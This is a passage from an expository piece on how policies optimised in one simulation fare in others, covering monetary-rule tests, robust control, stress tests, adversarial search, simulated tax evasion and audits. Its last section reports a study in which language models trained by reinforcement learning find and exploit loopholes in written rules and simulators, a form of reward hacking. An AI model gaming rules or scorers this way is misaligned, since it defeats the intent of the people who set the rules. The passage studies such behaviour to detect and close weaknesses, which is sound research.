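Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon used Lucas's reasoning to object to the remedy, according to Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. The remedy compares economies in which people treat the current rule as permanent. But if governments change their rules when economists recommend it, rational people will expect further changes and act accordingly.

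Some of the supposedly fixed parameters may also depend on policy. Many DSGE models use Calvo pricing, in which every firm has the same fixed chance of resetting its price in any quarter. If inflation rose to 20%, real firms would presumably change their prices more often. An optimiser that moves inflation well outside its past range therefore relies on a reset probability that no longer holds, which is the fault Lucas found in the older models.

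Basing a model on preferences and technology also leaves many details open. Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005), in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, found that a simple rule for stabilising wage inflation performed nearly as well as the optimal policy and worked well when parameters and shocks were uncertain. But the optimal policy was very sensitive to how the model represented wage contracts, so two models could both satisfy the Lucas critique and still imply different policies.

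### Testing a rule away from home

Economists don't agree on a model, so they can optimise a rule in one and test it in others. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) does this with five models of the US economy. One consists of two equations derived from optimising behaviour. The other four are larger and fitted to US data: the Fuhrer–Moore model, in which inflation and output are slow to change; FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model; the MSR model; and John Taylor's multicountry model.

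Their rules have the form

iₜ = ρ·iₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ)(r* + πᶠ) + α(πᶠ − π*) + β·yᶠ

where i is the short-term interest rate, r* is its average level after inflation, πᶠ is forecast inflation and π* is the inflation target. The output gap, y, is the difference between actual output and the economy's potential, and yᶠ is its forecast. A high ρ makes the interest rate move gradually. The optimiser chose ρ, α, β and how far ahead to forecast, and it minimised

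L = Var(π) + λ·Var(y)

subject to a limit on how much the interest rate could jump about.

Economists can derive the weight λ in the objective from household welfare, but a technical choice in the model can change its value a hundredfold. Calvo contracts, which have random length, imply a λ of about 0.01, while contracts of fixed length imply about 1. Levin and colleagues tried values of 0, 1/3, 1 and 3.

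The table gives results for λ = 1/3. Each figure is the percentage by which a rule's loss exceeds that of a rule tailored to the test model. The tailored rule responds only to current conditions and moves the interest rate as much as the tested rule does.

| Rule optimised in | Two-equation | Fuhrer–Moore | FRB/US | MSR | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-equation | – | 174 | 33 | 5 | 14 |
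| Fuhrer–Moore | 831 | – | 5 | 27 | 12 |
| FRB/US | 85 | 6 | – | 2 | 2 |
| MSR | 81 | 27 | 0 | – | 5 |
| Taylor | 10 | 22 | 17 | 20 | – |
| All five (average loss) | 19 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 1 |

The Fuhrer–Moore rule responds to a forecast of the output gap a year ahead. This works in its own model, where output changes slowly, but not in the two-equation model, which has very little built-in persistence. When rules are moved among the four larger models, no loss exceeds 27%, so the main risk is in moving a rule between the two-equation model and the others.

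The tests in the table used accurate forecasts from the model that represented the real economy. Levin and colleagues also tested some rules with forecasts from the model in which they had optimised each rule, and the rules usually performed worse. With λ = 3, the rule from the MSR model matched the tailored rule in Taylor's model when its forecasts were accurate, but its loss was 45% higher when the forecasts came from the MSR model.

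### Rules that destabilise expectations

With λ at 1 or 3, the Fuhrer–Moore rule failed in a different way in the two-equation model, by allowing multiple equilibria. The rule then no longer determines a single path for the economy, and inflation can rise just because people expect it to.

Levin and colleagues checked ten rules from earlier research for multiple equilibria, and only two gave a single equilibrium in all five models. The worst rule raised the interest rate by nearly 35 percentage points for each point of inflation forecast fifteen quarters ahead. Its designers had chosen it in a model with adaptive expectations, where people base their forecasts on past experience. The public in such a model doesn't respond to the rule itself, so nothing steered the optimiser away from an extreme coefficient. The rule produced multiple equilibria in all five test models, which assume rational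 expectations.

Another of the ten rules approximates a reference rule used at the Bank of Canada, and it failed in four of the five models. All five models describe the United States, so this result is little evidence of how the rule would perform in Canada. Levin and colleagues also acknowledge that multiple equilibria may not arise if people learn from experience instead of forming rational expectations.

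The safest rules used forecasts no more than a year ahead, responded to the current output gap and changed the interest rate gradually. Long forecast horizons were the main problem. They also brought little benefit, since the best horizon never exceeded four quarters when the rule could respond to output.

### Why simple rules travelled better

In 1999 the same three economists had used the four larger models to compare rules that set the interest rate in response to current and past data. Rules with three coefficients, optimised in FRB/US, came close to the best attainable trade-off between inflation and output in the other three models.

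They then optimised rules with twelve coefficients in the MSR model, so that the interest rate could respond separately to consumption, investment, inventories and government spending. The extra coefficients gave a visible but modest improvement in the MSR model. The rules also performed fairly well in FRB/US, but in Taylor's model they did much worse than the best three-coefficient rules.

The extra coefficients were tuned to the lags of one model, and other models have different lags. These coefficients also added little, because the current output gap, average inflation over the past year and last quarter's interest rate already contain nearly all the information the rule needs. Williams (1999), in *Simple Rules for Monetary Policy*, likewise found that more complicated rules reduced fluctuations only trivially in FRB/US.

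In 1988, Hall and colleagues saw no strong theoretical reason for a simple rule to be robust, unless it was so inefficient that changing the model made no difference. The three-coefficient rules were not inefficient in this way, because they performed nearly as well as the best rules in each model.

The rules may have performed well in models they weren't optimised for partly because the four models resemble one another. In all four, spending depends on long-term interest rates, which depend on where people expect short-term rates to go. A small rise in short-term rates that people expect to last therefore has a large effect, and the best value of ρ was close to 1 in every model. When the economists replaced the long-term rate with the short-term one in the Fuhrer–Moore model, the best ρ fell from 0.85–0.95 to 0.56–0.80. If real households and firms look ahead less than these models assume,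 the case for gradual changes weakens in all four, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal the problem.

### Models that agree on a shock and disagree on a rule

Taylor and Wieland (2012), in *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models*, introduced a database that lets researchers run many macroeconomic models side by side. They compared Taylor's 1993 multicountry model, a model by Smets and Wouters, and one based on the work of Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans.

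The three models agree closely about the effects of a surprise increase in the interest rate. In each, a rise of one percentage point lowers output by about 0.35% and inflation by about 0.2 percentage points. Despite this similarity, policies optimised in one model suited the others when the loss function ignored output, but some failed badly when it gave output and inflation equal weight.

Taylor and Wieland express the damage as the rise in the standard deviation of inflation that would do equal harm. The table compares each rule with the best four-coefficient rule for the model in which they tested it.

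| Type of rule | From Smets–Wouters, tested in Taylor's model | From Taylor's model, tested in Smets–Wouters |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and output gap | 2.64 | 1.53 |
| Inflation, output growth and last interest rate | 2.28 | 1.21 |
| Inflation, current and past output gap, and last interest rate | 2.71 | 7.18 |

The four-coefficient rule from Taylor's model also produced multiple equilibria in the third model. In the other direction, the four-coefficient rule did barely worse than the simplest one. Simpler rules therefore avoided the worst result but still didn't perform well. The two-coefficient rules are closer to what Hall and colleagues had in mind, because their robustness comes partly from being mediocre in every model.

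Part of the trouble may be that the models define the output gap differently. Taylor's model measures potential output as a steady trend. The Smets–Wouters model measures it as what the economy would produce if prices adjusted freely, which can jump when a shock hits. The best rule in the Smets–Wouters model responds mainly to changes in the gap, while the best rule in Taylor's model responds to its level. A rule moved from one model to the other keeps its coefficients but applies them to a different quantity.

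The third model has a more basic limitation. Apart from monetary policy surprises, it includes only two shocks, both to technology, and these cause little inflation. The loss hardly changes over a wide range of rules, and the best three-coefficient rule that Taylor and Wieland found had very extreme coefficients. When a model omits most of the disturbances a rule must handle, the score does not penalise extreme rules. Taylor and Wieland caution that the model may not be suitable for evaluating interest-rate rules.

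Their measure also shows that a large percentage increase in loss can be small in absolute terms. In the third model, one change of rule more than tripled the loss but was equivalent to only 0.04 points of inflation variability. In Taylor's model, a change that doubled the loss was equivalent to 2.14 points. The 831% in the table from Levin and colleagues could therefore be less alarming than it looks if the best attainable loss in that model is small.

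### Acting less when the effect is uncertain

Economists have developed several ways to protect a policy against errors in the model. The oldest dates from 1967, when William Brainard showed that policymakers should use less of an instrument when they are unsure how strongly it works.

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by T points, and each point on the interest rate lowers it by an uncertain amount with mean a and standard deviation σ. If the bank raises the rate by u, the expected squared miss is

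(T − a·u)² + σ²u²

which is smallest when

u = a·T / (a² + σ²)

With T = 2 and a = 0.5, a bank that is certain of the effect raises the rate by 4 points. An uncertain bank with σ = 0.5 raises it by only 2 points, because the uncertainty added by a larger increase would outweigh the further fall in inflation.

Hall and colleagues proposed a similar correction for large models. They add a penalty to the loss:

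B · Σⱼ σⱼ²(uⱼ − ūⱼ)²

Here uⱼ is the setting of instrument j, ūⱼ is its baseline, σⱼ measures the uncertainty about its effect, and B sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty makes the optimiser rely more on instruments whose effects are well known, such as government spending in the models of the time. But σⱼ usually comes from the same model, so the penalty will be too small if the model is wrong about an instrument's effect and understates the uncertainty.

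Restraint is not always the safer response to uncertainty. If a central bank is unsure whether inflation will fade or become self-reinforcing, waiting may be riskier than acting.

### Averaging over models

Levin and colleagues also optimised a single rule for all five models at once, by minimising the average loss

L̄ = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + L₅) / 5

This amounts to believing that each model is equally likely to be right. The last row of their results above shows how well it worked: the highest excess loss fell from 831% to 19%. They then rounded the coefficients to obtain a benchmark rule:

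iₜ = iₜ₋₁ + 0.4(πᶠ − π*) + 0.4y

where πᶠ is the forecast for inflation a year ahead. For λ of 1/3 or 1, its loss is never more than about 20% above that of the tailored rule. For a central bank that cares only about inflation, it is a poor choice, with excess losses of 278% in the two-equation model and 379% in the MSR model. A rule can therefore be robust to the choice of model and still depend on the choice of objective.

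Taylor and Wieland found that averaging also made rules with three or four coefficients fairly robust across their models, while keeping much of the benefit of adjusting interest rates gradually.

These results come from the same models that the optimiser used to choose the rule. A stricter test would optimise the rule over all but one of the models and then try it in the one left out. Hall and colleagues made the related criticism in 1988 that averaging suits a choice among a few specific models but can't deal with uncertainty in general. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the models share, and the same is true of Muratore and colleagues' random draws.

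### Planning for the worst case

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control from engineering for policymakers who can't put probabilities on the ways their model might be wrong. The policymaker starts from one model and imagines an opponent who distorts it to do as much harm as possible. In its general form the problem is

min over u, max over w: E Σ βᵗ [loss(x, u) − θw²]

where x is the state of the economy, u is policy, w is the distortion and β discounts the future. The term θw² makes large distortions expensive for the opponent. A very high θ means that the policymaker trusts the model, and a low θ allows for larger errors.

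Take a single period in which inflation will be 3 points above target unless the central bank acts. Each point on the interest rate removes one point of inflation, and the opponent can add w. The loss is the square of excess inflation plus the square of the rate increase, so the bank solves

min over u, max over w: (3 − u + w)² + u² − θw²

For a given u, the most harmful distortion is w = (3 − u)/(θ − 1), provided θ is above 1. Substituting this gives the best u.

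| Trust in the model, θ | Rate increase | Loss if the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The bank raises the rate by more as its trust in the model falls, which is the opposite of Brainard's advice. Brainard's policymaker is unsure of the instrument's effect, so using it less reduces the risk. The bank in the robust-control example instead fears extra inflation from other sources, and a stronger response protects against it.

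Critics say worst-case design is too cautious because it gives up performance in likely circumstances to guard against unlikely ones. The last column shows how much performance it gives up when no distortion occurs. Defenders answer that θ can limit the opponent to distortions so small that they would have been hard to detect in past data. This rules out implausible distortions, but fairly large errors remain possible if the data contain little evidence about a policy.

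Levin and colleagues point out that robust control guards against disturbances around one model, whereas comparing several models suits economists who disagree about the basic structure of the economy. A central bank could reasonably use both.

### Interest-rate rules learned by trial and error

RL can produce interest-rate rules that the older methods handle poorly, such as rules that respond differently when interest rates approach zero. Levin and colleagues left the lower limit on interest rates out of their analysis, partly because of the computation it required. RL offers less for small or linear models. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally match or beat RL wherever they can be computed.

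Cross-model tests are more important for RL for two reasons. A neural network may have thousands of adjustable parameters, and in 1999 twelve were enough to tie a rule to one model's lags. The damage depends on how differently the network behaves from a simple rule, so researchers need to test each trained network in other models. Rawat also warns that RL can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. If a learned rule does badly in a second model, it could have exploited the first model or just not been fully trained. Comparing it with a well-chosen simple rule in both models would help researchers tell which.

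Dubey and colleagues plan to study language models trained in DSGE simulators, including a test across simulators. The older experiments suggest that the study should report unstable outcomes separately from average losses, because a rule with multiple equilibria has no single loss to average.

### The inflation that FRB/US missed

FRB/US made an error large enough to matter when it failed to predict the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Furman's *What If?* (November 2026) explains that this happened because inflation in the model responds very little to economic activity. Furman used FRB/US to simulate alternative versions of recent US history, with the language model Claude running the simulations under his direction.

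This response is weak in the simulations. Without the American Rescue Plan, the large 2021 stimulus package, unemployment would have been about 0.9 percentage points higher at its peak, while core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would have been less than 0.2 percentage points lower. Monetary policy has a similar trade-off.

| Rule the Fed follows from mid-2021 | Largest rise in unemployment, in points | Largest fall in core inflation, in points |
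|---|---|---|
| Inertial rule | about 0.9 | about 0.1 |
| Taylor's 1993 rule or the balanced-approach rule | about 2 | at most a third |
| First-difference rule | 3.7 | 0.8 |

An optimiser that weighed unemployment against inflation in this model would tend to favour large stimulus and late interest-rate rises, because the model predicts almost no inflation from either.

A hypothetical calculation shows when this becomes exploitation. Suppose unemployment is 1 point above target, inflation is on target, and the loss is the sum of the two squared misses. Doing nothing gives a loss of 1. If the model predicts that the full stimulus will lower unemployment by 0.9 points and raise inflation by 0.2, the predicted loss is 0.05, so the optimiser selects it. If the stimulus really raises inflation by 1.5 points, the loss is 2.26, and the best stimulus is about 30% of the size. The full stimulus is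 worse than doing nothing if it really raises inflation by more than about 1 point.

Nobody knows the true effect of the 2021 package, and supply shocks also pushed up prices. Furman says only that FRB/US may understate how much inflation would change under alternative policies. The example shows that an optimiser could have exploited the error, and in which direction its policy would have been wrong.

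Before each simulation, Furman's method adjusts every equation so that the model's baseline reproduces the actual data exactly, quarter by quarter. The model's fit to history therefore does not reveal errors in how it responds to policy.

Furman attributes part of the weakness to parameters estimated in calm periods. The Fed's success in controlling inflation may have contributed. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever strong demand threatens to push up prices, high inflation will rarely follow strong demand in the data, and the estimated link between them will look weak. An optimiser that relies on this estimate would recommend abandoning the policy that made the link look weak, much as Lucas would have predicted.

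Versions of the model also differ. *Real-time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (Tetlow, 2010) used 46 versions of FRB/US to study the uncertainty policymakers faced at the time and what it meant for simple interest-rate rules. Such a set is convenient for testing a rule, but versions estimated on much the same calm decades could all understate how much inflation responds.

Testing a rule in a model with a different structure can reveal more. In FRB/US, the rise in energy and food prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed core inflation by less than 0.05 percentage points, because these prices barely spill over into wages and other prices. Furman notes that estimates with larger effects include this spillover. An optimiser working in FRB/US would have almost no reason to raise interest rates after an energy shock. A central bank could test that advice in a model with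 the spillover to see how much it depends on the spillover being so weak in FRB/US.

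## Stress tests and adversarial search

A ministry with a tax or pandemic simulation often has no second model in which to test a policy, but it can change the one it has. A stress test re-runs the simulation with the same policy but different parameters or shocks, and measures how much the results vary. In adversarial search, a second optimiser looks for the parameters or shocks under which the policy does worst.

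### What a stress test can vary

In section one's tax example, the optimiser returned a rate of 100% because it relied on a fitted line that puts the tax base at 100(1 − 0.5t). An obvious stress test is to vary the slope of 0.5 by a fifth in each direction. The 100% rate passes easily, raising between 40 and 60, while the old 40% rate raises between 30 and 34.

The 100% rate passes the stress test because the test doesn't vary the term that the simulation gets wrong. Above 40%, avoidance shrinks the real base by a further c(t − 0.4)², where the coefficient c is 125 in reality and 0 in the simulation. Analysts often vary parameters by a percentage, which would leave c at zero. To test other values, they would first have to think of avoidance and add the term to the model. They would then find that the 100% rate raises 50 − 0.36c, which is less than the 32 from a 40% rate whenever c exceeds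 50.

### A pandemic policy under calibration errors

Some of the AI Economist's designers stress-tested learned pandemic policies. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Alexander Trott and colleagues simulated the United States from March 2020. In the simulation, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. each set restrictions on a ten-level scale and can change them at most once every 28 days. Every 90 days, the federal government sets a payment of up to about $55 per person per day. Stricter rules slow infection after 29 days and raise unemployment.

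Each of the 52 governments learns by RL to maximise a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output. Nobody knows what weights the real governments used, so Trott and colleagues inferred the weights under which the real policies would score highest.

In the simulation, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% compared with the real policies, and 33 of the 51 states did better. The learned restrictions were stricter at first and eased sooner. Deaths fell considerably, and average unemployment rose.

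The stress test varied two effects of restrictions without retraining the policies. It multiplied the effect on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and the effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The learned policies kept their advantage under most combinations of these factors and lost it only where the changes were large.

The ranges are hard to justify from the model's fit. The simulation explains 80% of the variance in unemployment in the 2020 data but only 39% of the variance in deaths. For early 2021, which the calibration did not use, the figures are 54% and 35%. Yet the test allows an error of 50% in the unemployment response and only 15% in the transmission response, the part of the model with the poorer fit. Infections compound, so even a 15% error may change deaths a great deal, but a larger error could be serious for the same reason. The calibration also used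 data from all of 2020. A government choosing a policy in March 2020 would not have had most of that data, so it would have needed a much wider range.

The comparison also favours the learned policies because they adjust restrictions in response to infections and unemployment in each altered simulation, while the real policies are a fixed historical record. Real governments would also have reacted if the virus had spread faster. Some of the learned policies' apparent robustness may therefore come from comparing them with policies that cannot adapt.

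Multiplying two responses can't test effects that the simulation leaves out. In this model, infections don't spread between states. The model also ignores the possibility that people tire of complying, so a second lockdown works as well as the first. Trott and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and suggest that new restrictions might work less well after a long strict period.

The grid also does not test the objective, because it holds constant the weight the federal government places on health relative to the economy. The learned federal policy paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. In the federal score, each dollar paid out adds a dollar to output and subtracts at least a dollar in borrowing costs, so payments can help only by making states willing to accept stricter restrictions. The score gives no credit for relieving hardship among the unemployed.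 When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy, average payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion.

### Training on many simulators

Robot engineers often build the variation into training instead of testing for it afterwards. They train a policy on many copies of a simulator, each with different masses, friction and delays, so that it can't rely on any one set of values. They then have to decide how many copies are enough. Muratore and colleagues, who analysed the simulation optimisation bias described in section two, designed an algorithm called SPOTA that uses an estimate of the policy's remaining weakness to decide when to stop:

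1. Draw a set of random simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set and re-optimise the policy on it, starting from the candidate. This gives a reference policy. Repeat the step several times.
3. Run the candidate and each reference on the simulators that shaped the reference, using the same starting conditions and noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. Average these gaps, and resample them to obtain an upper confidence limit on the average.
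5. Stop if the limit is below a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, increase the number of simulators and start again.

Step 2 makes this more informative than an ordinary stress test because the reference policy shows roughly what score was achievable. Without that comparison, a low score in a difficult simulator may only mean that no policy does well there.

On average, SPOTA's estimate exceeds the candidate's true loss, as section two's spending example shows. Moving an amount θ of spending yields θξ − θ²/2, where ξ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A candidate trained on a single draw of +1 sets θ = 1. If the fresh draw used to train the reference is also +1, the two policies are the same and the gap is zero. If the fresh draw is −1, the reference sets θ = −1 and earns ½, while the candidate earns −1½, a gap of 2. The average gap is therefore 1, twice the candidate's true loss of ½ relative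 to the best policy. With ten draws in each set, the average gap falls to 0.1 and the average true loss to 0.05. The estimate is too high because each reference is evaluated on the draws it was optimised for. SPOTA therefore tends to train for longer than necessary, which is safer than stopping too early.

Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to balance a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all ten with the pole, even though they had solved both tasks in simulation. Policies trained on randomised simulators succeeded in most cases, whether they came from SPOTA or from an older method without its stop rule. So the randomisation probably accounts for most of the success, and SPOTA's main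 addition is the estimate of how much performance is still missing.

As section two noted, such an estimate applies only to new simulators drawn from the same distribution. If a finance ministry used SPOTA on the tax example and varied only the slope, between 0.4 and 0.5, the best rate would be 100% in every draw, so the estimated gap would be zero and SPOTA would accept that rate in the first round. Muratore and colleagues state that no method can yet estimate how well a policy will transfer to a system from an unknown distribution.

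The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because every round trains several reference policies as well as the candidate. Training can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. If the reference policies are poor, the gap looks small and the candidate looks better than it is.

### Scenario discovery

An average over random simulators does not show which conditions make a policy fail. Analysts can search for those conditions using robust decision making, an approach RAND Corporation researchers developed for problems where experts disagree about the model. They run a proposed policy under thousands of parameter combinations and mark each run as a success or a failure. They then look for a short description that covers most of the failures, a step called scenario discovery.

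A common algorithm for this starts with the full range of every parameter. It repeatedly trims a thin slice off one range, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. The result is a box, such as "avoidance above this level and growth below that one". Analysts judge the box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of runs inside it that are failures.

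Suppose the ministry is considering an 80% tax rate and counts it as a failure if it raises less revenue than a 40% rate would. The analysts draw the slope evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and the avoidance coefficient evenly between 0 and 250. The 80% rate fails in half the runs. A box containing every run with a coefficient above 125, whatever the slope, has coverage and density of about 93%. The ministry can conclude that the slope hardly matters and that it should find out how easily people can avoid the tax.

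Nobody has to agree on probabilities before the runs start. The officials only have to judge afterwards whether a coefficient above 125 is plausible, so any disagreement will at least be about something specific. But the results still depend on the ranges tested. If the analysts had stopped at a coefficient of 100, the 80% rate would have failed in only about 1% of runs and looked very safe.

Random sampling is also bad at finding rare combinations of parameter values. If a policy fails only when each of four parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range, about one random run in 10,000 will show the failure. An optimiser can search for such a combination by following falls in the policy's score.

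### Adversarial search as an algorithm

The full procedure alternates between two optimisers:

1. Define the set of models that fit the data.
2. Optimise the policy in one of them and put that model on a list.
3. Search the whole set for the model in which the policy scores lowest, and add it to the list.
4. Choose a new policy, the one whose lowest score across the listed models is highest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search finds no model that is worse for the policy than those already on the list.

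In the tax example, the set contains a model for every avoidance coefficient from 0 to 125. These models are identical at rates up to 40%, so all of them fit the historical data perfectly. The planner starts with a coefficient of 0 and chooses a 100% rate, with predicted revenue of 50. The second optimiser finds that revenue at this rate falls to 5 when the coefficient is 125. With both models on the list, the planner chooses a rate of about 61.4%, which raises 42.6 in the first model and 39.0 in the second. Another search finds no model in which this rate raises less than 39.0, so the procedure stops.

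The government is now guaranteed revenue of at least 39, provided the true coefficient lies in the set. If the coefficient is 1,000, a 61.4% rate raises only about 14, less than half what the old 40% rate would raise. The historical data can't rule this out, so the recommendation depends on which coefficients the analysts include in the set.

| Largest coefficient in the set | Chosen tax rate | Guaranteed revenue |
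|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0 |
| 25 | 80% | 44.8 |
| 125 | 61.4% | 39.0 |
| 1,000 | 45.6% | 33.8 |
| No limit | 40% | 32.0 |

Without a limit, the search recommends returning to the highest rate the government has already tried. That is reasonable advice for a government that knows nothing about avoidance, but it makes the optimiser useless. RL researchers face the same problem when they train a policy against an agent that tries to make it fail. Muratore and colleagues note that an unrestricted adversary can always create situations in which the policy can't succeed, so the policy learns nothing. Robust control, described in the previous section, avoids this by penalising the adversary for large distortions.

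New data can shrink the set. After a year at 45%, the base would be 0.3 points below the fitted line if the coefficient is 125, as in section one, but 2.5 points below if it is 1,000. A ministry that can measure the base to within a point couldn't tell 125 from 0, but it could rule out 1,000. So a small trial may eliminate the most dangerous models even if it is too noisy to identify the right one.

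The choice of rate also depends on the criterion. If nobody avoids the tax, a 61.4% rate raises 7.4 less than a 100% rate. Robust decision making often minimises the largest regret, which is the difference between a policy's result and the best result possible in the same model. For coefficients from 0 to 125, the rate with the smallest maximum regret is about 74%, which never falls more than about 3.3 short of the best. It raises 36 in the worst case, compared with 39 at 61.4%, but raises more in favourable cases. It is also riskier if the upper limit of 125 is wrong, since a coefficient of 1,000 would wipe out the tax base at 74%.

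### Breaking a large model

The tax search is easy because the worst coefficient is always the largest one. A large simulation has many parameters, and they may interact. Suppose a loss equals 100 times a times b, where a and b are parameters that are normally zero. Raising only one of them to 0.5 leaves the loss at zero, but raising both to 0.5 increases it to 25. Analysts who vary one parameter at a time will miss this. Trying every combination isn't practical either, because 20 parameters with three values each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

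Miller's *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models* (1998) proposed using an optimiser to "break" a model's implications. An analyst picks a conclusion drawn from the model, and a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, looks for parameter changes that overturn it. The test targets the model itself, so analysts can run it before anyone proposes a policy.

Miller demonstrated the method on World3, which simulates the world economy from 1900 to 2100 and was the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* explains that a reader can often work out how a small part of the model behaves. The stock of non-renewable resources, for example, can only fall, at a rate that depends on population and consumption per person. But the model's full diagram has too many connections to understand at a glance. Miller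 found small but powerful non-linear effects that may point to weaknesses in the model.

When a search breaks a model, the real economy may be fragile in the way the search suggests, or the simulation may be wrong under those conditions. A second optimiser can exploit a simulation's errors just as a planner can. In the tax example, a coefficient of 1,000 and a rate of 100% give a tax base of −310. A search for the lowest revenue would return this combination, though avoidance cannot push real revenue below zero. The result exposes a missing floor at zero in the formula, which is worth fixing but is not evidence about real tax avoidance.

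A search that finds no failure is also inconclusive, because it may have stopped too early. In the pandemic experiments where the proxy omitted political cost, large networks found a way to raise the proxy that small networks missed. A ministry therefore learns little from a quick search for weaknesses in a planner it trained for days.

### Searching for profitable lies

People respond to a policy, so a second optimiser can also simulate their responses. Auction design is a simple example. Economists know the best auction for a single item under standard assumptions, but Trott and colleagues note that even auctions with two items and several bidders are not fully understood analytically. Computer scientists therefore train neural networks to decide who wins and what each bidder pays, using the values that bidders report and may lie about.

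Suppose one bidder values a painting at 10 and another at 6. If a simulation assumes that both bid their true values, an auction in which the winner pays their own bid raises 10, and one in which the winner pays the second-highest bid raises 6. An optimiser would choose the first design. But in that auction, the higher bidder would gain nothing by bidding 10 and nearly 4 by bidding just above 6, so the extra revenue exists only because the simulation assumes honest bids.

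Systems such as RegretNet search for the lie during training. A bidder's regret is

max over b of u(v, b) − u(v, v)

where u(v, b) is the gain of a bidder whose true value is v and who reports b, with the other bids held fixed. For each simulated auction, one optimiser adjusts b to find the most profitable lie. The other adjusts the auction to raise revenue minus a penalty on regret. With a penalty of 2 per unit of regret, the first auction scores about 10 − 2 × 4 = 2. The second scores 6, because no lie helps either bidder, so the optimiser now picks the second.

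The search may miss the best lie, which would make the true regret higher than the measured regret. It also considers only one liar at a time. The second auction passes the test perfectly, but two bidders can still collude. If the weaker one agrees to bid zero, the other gets the painting for nothing.

### Tax schemes and audits that evolve together

Tax evasion takes more steps than a single false bid. *Modeling tax evasion with genetic algorithms* (Warner, Wijesinghe and colleagues, 2014) describes a prototype that generates evasion schemes. Its inputs are lists of asset types and tax entities, and the rules for exchanges between the entities. The algorithm evolves sequences of transactions within a network of entities that own one another. The best schemes are those that reduce tax the most for the lowest expected penalty.

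The prototype searches for schemes that inflate an asset's basis, which is roughly what tax law treats as its cost. An owner who buys an asset for 100 and sells it for 200 owes tax on a gain of 100. If the owner first passes the asset between related entities in a way that raises its recorded basis to 180, the taxable gain falls to 20, even though the economic gain is still 100.

A tax authority will respond to such schemes, so *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) evolves a population of schemes alongside a population of rules for choosing which transactions to audit. As the audits get better at catching the current schemes, other schemes become more profitable and spread, and the audits have to change again. In tests with a known scheme called iBOB, the two populations went through cycles like those biologists observe in co-evolving species.

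The tax-rate search stopped after two rounds, but the cycle between audits and evasion has no natural end. The final audit policy is not necessarily better than an earlier one, because it may suit only the schemes common at that point. One precaution is to keep a list of every scheme, as the tax-rate search does with its models, and score each audit policy against the whole list. Hemberg and colleagues suggest using their system for early warning of the schemes that a change in audits is likely to encourage, which doesn't require the cycle to settle. However, the simulated evaders, like the taxpayers in the AI Economist, can use only the assets, entities and exchanges that the designers entered.

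### Searching written rules for loopholes

Language models can search the text of a rule directly, without a designer first translating it into a list of permitted exchanges. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed by amendment. The researchers removed those amendments and tested whether a language model would find the loopholes again. Another 20 are synthetic systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those synthetic systems into fictional worlds so that models get less help from remembering real institutions.

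The language model sees the rule, the scoring formula and any patches so far. It is instructed to score as highly as possible, with no mention of loopholes. It writes a plan in ordinary language. A second language model, acting as the simulator, translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from fixed dynamics and calculates the score. RL then makes high-scoring plans more likely. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a patch against it and adds it to the rule. Plans that break a patch earn nothing.

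Liu, Mou and colleagues compared RL with three search methods that leave the language model's parameters unchanged. The first samples all its plans at once, the second prompts the model repeatedly with the growing list of patches, and the third recombines and alters earlier plans. Each method could try the same number of plans. Recall is the share of known loopholes that a method found, and precision is the share of its strategies that matched a known loophole.

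| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, synthetic | Recall, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large sample | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| RL | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

RL did best on the real rules, but it had no advantage on the synthetic ones and came well behind two of the simpler methods on the fictional ones. Liu, Mou and colleagues explain that a planted loophole is soon exhausted, while real rules have several weaknesses, so a search that keeps adapting does better on them. Memory may also have helped with the real rules, since the loopholes were public knowledge and could have been in the language model's training data. But a single large sample did better on the fictional rules than on the real ones, so memory can't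 be the whole explanation. Four other language models trained in the same way found between 46% and 52% of the real loopholes.

The scores come from a simulator, so some high-scoring plans could exploit the simulator instead of the rule. Liu, Mou and colleagues made three relevant checks:

- People read 64 plans alongside the actions that the simulator had recorded for them. They accepted the recorded actions as a reasonable reading in 89.8% of their judgements, or 85.9% if one leaves out plans for which the simulator recorded no action.
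- People also checked the language model that matched strategies to known loopholes. It agreed with their final verdict on 93 of 100 pairs.
- The language model that writes the plans saw 441 pairs of plans and had to predict which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

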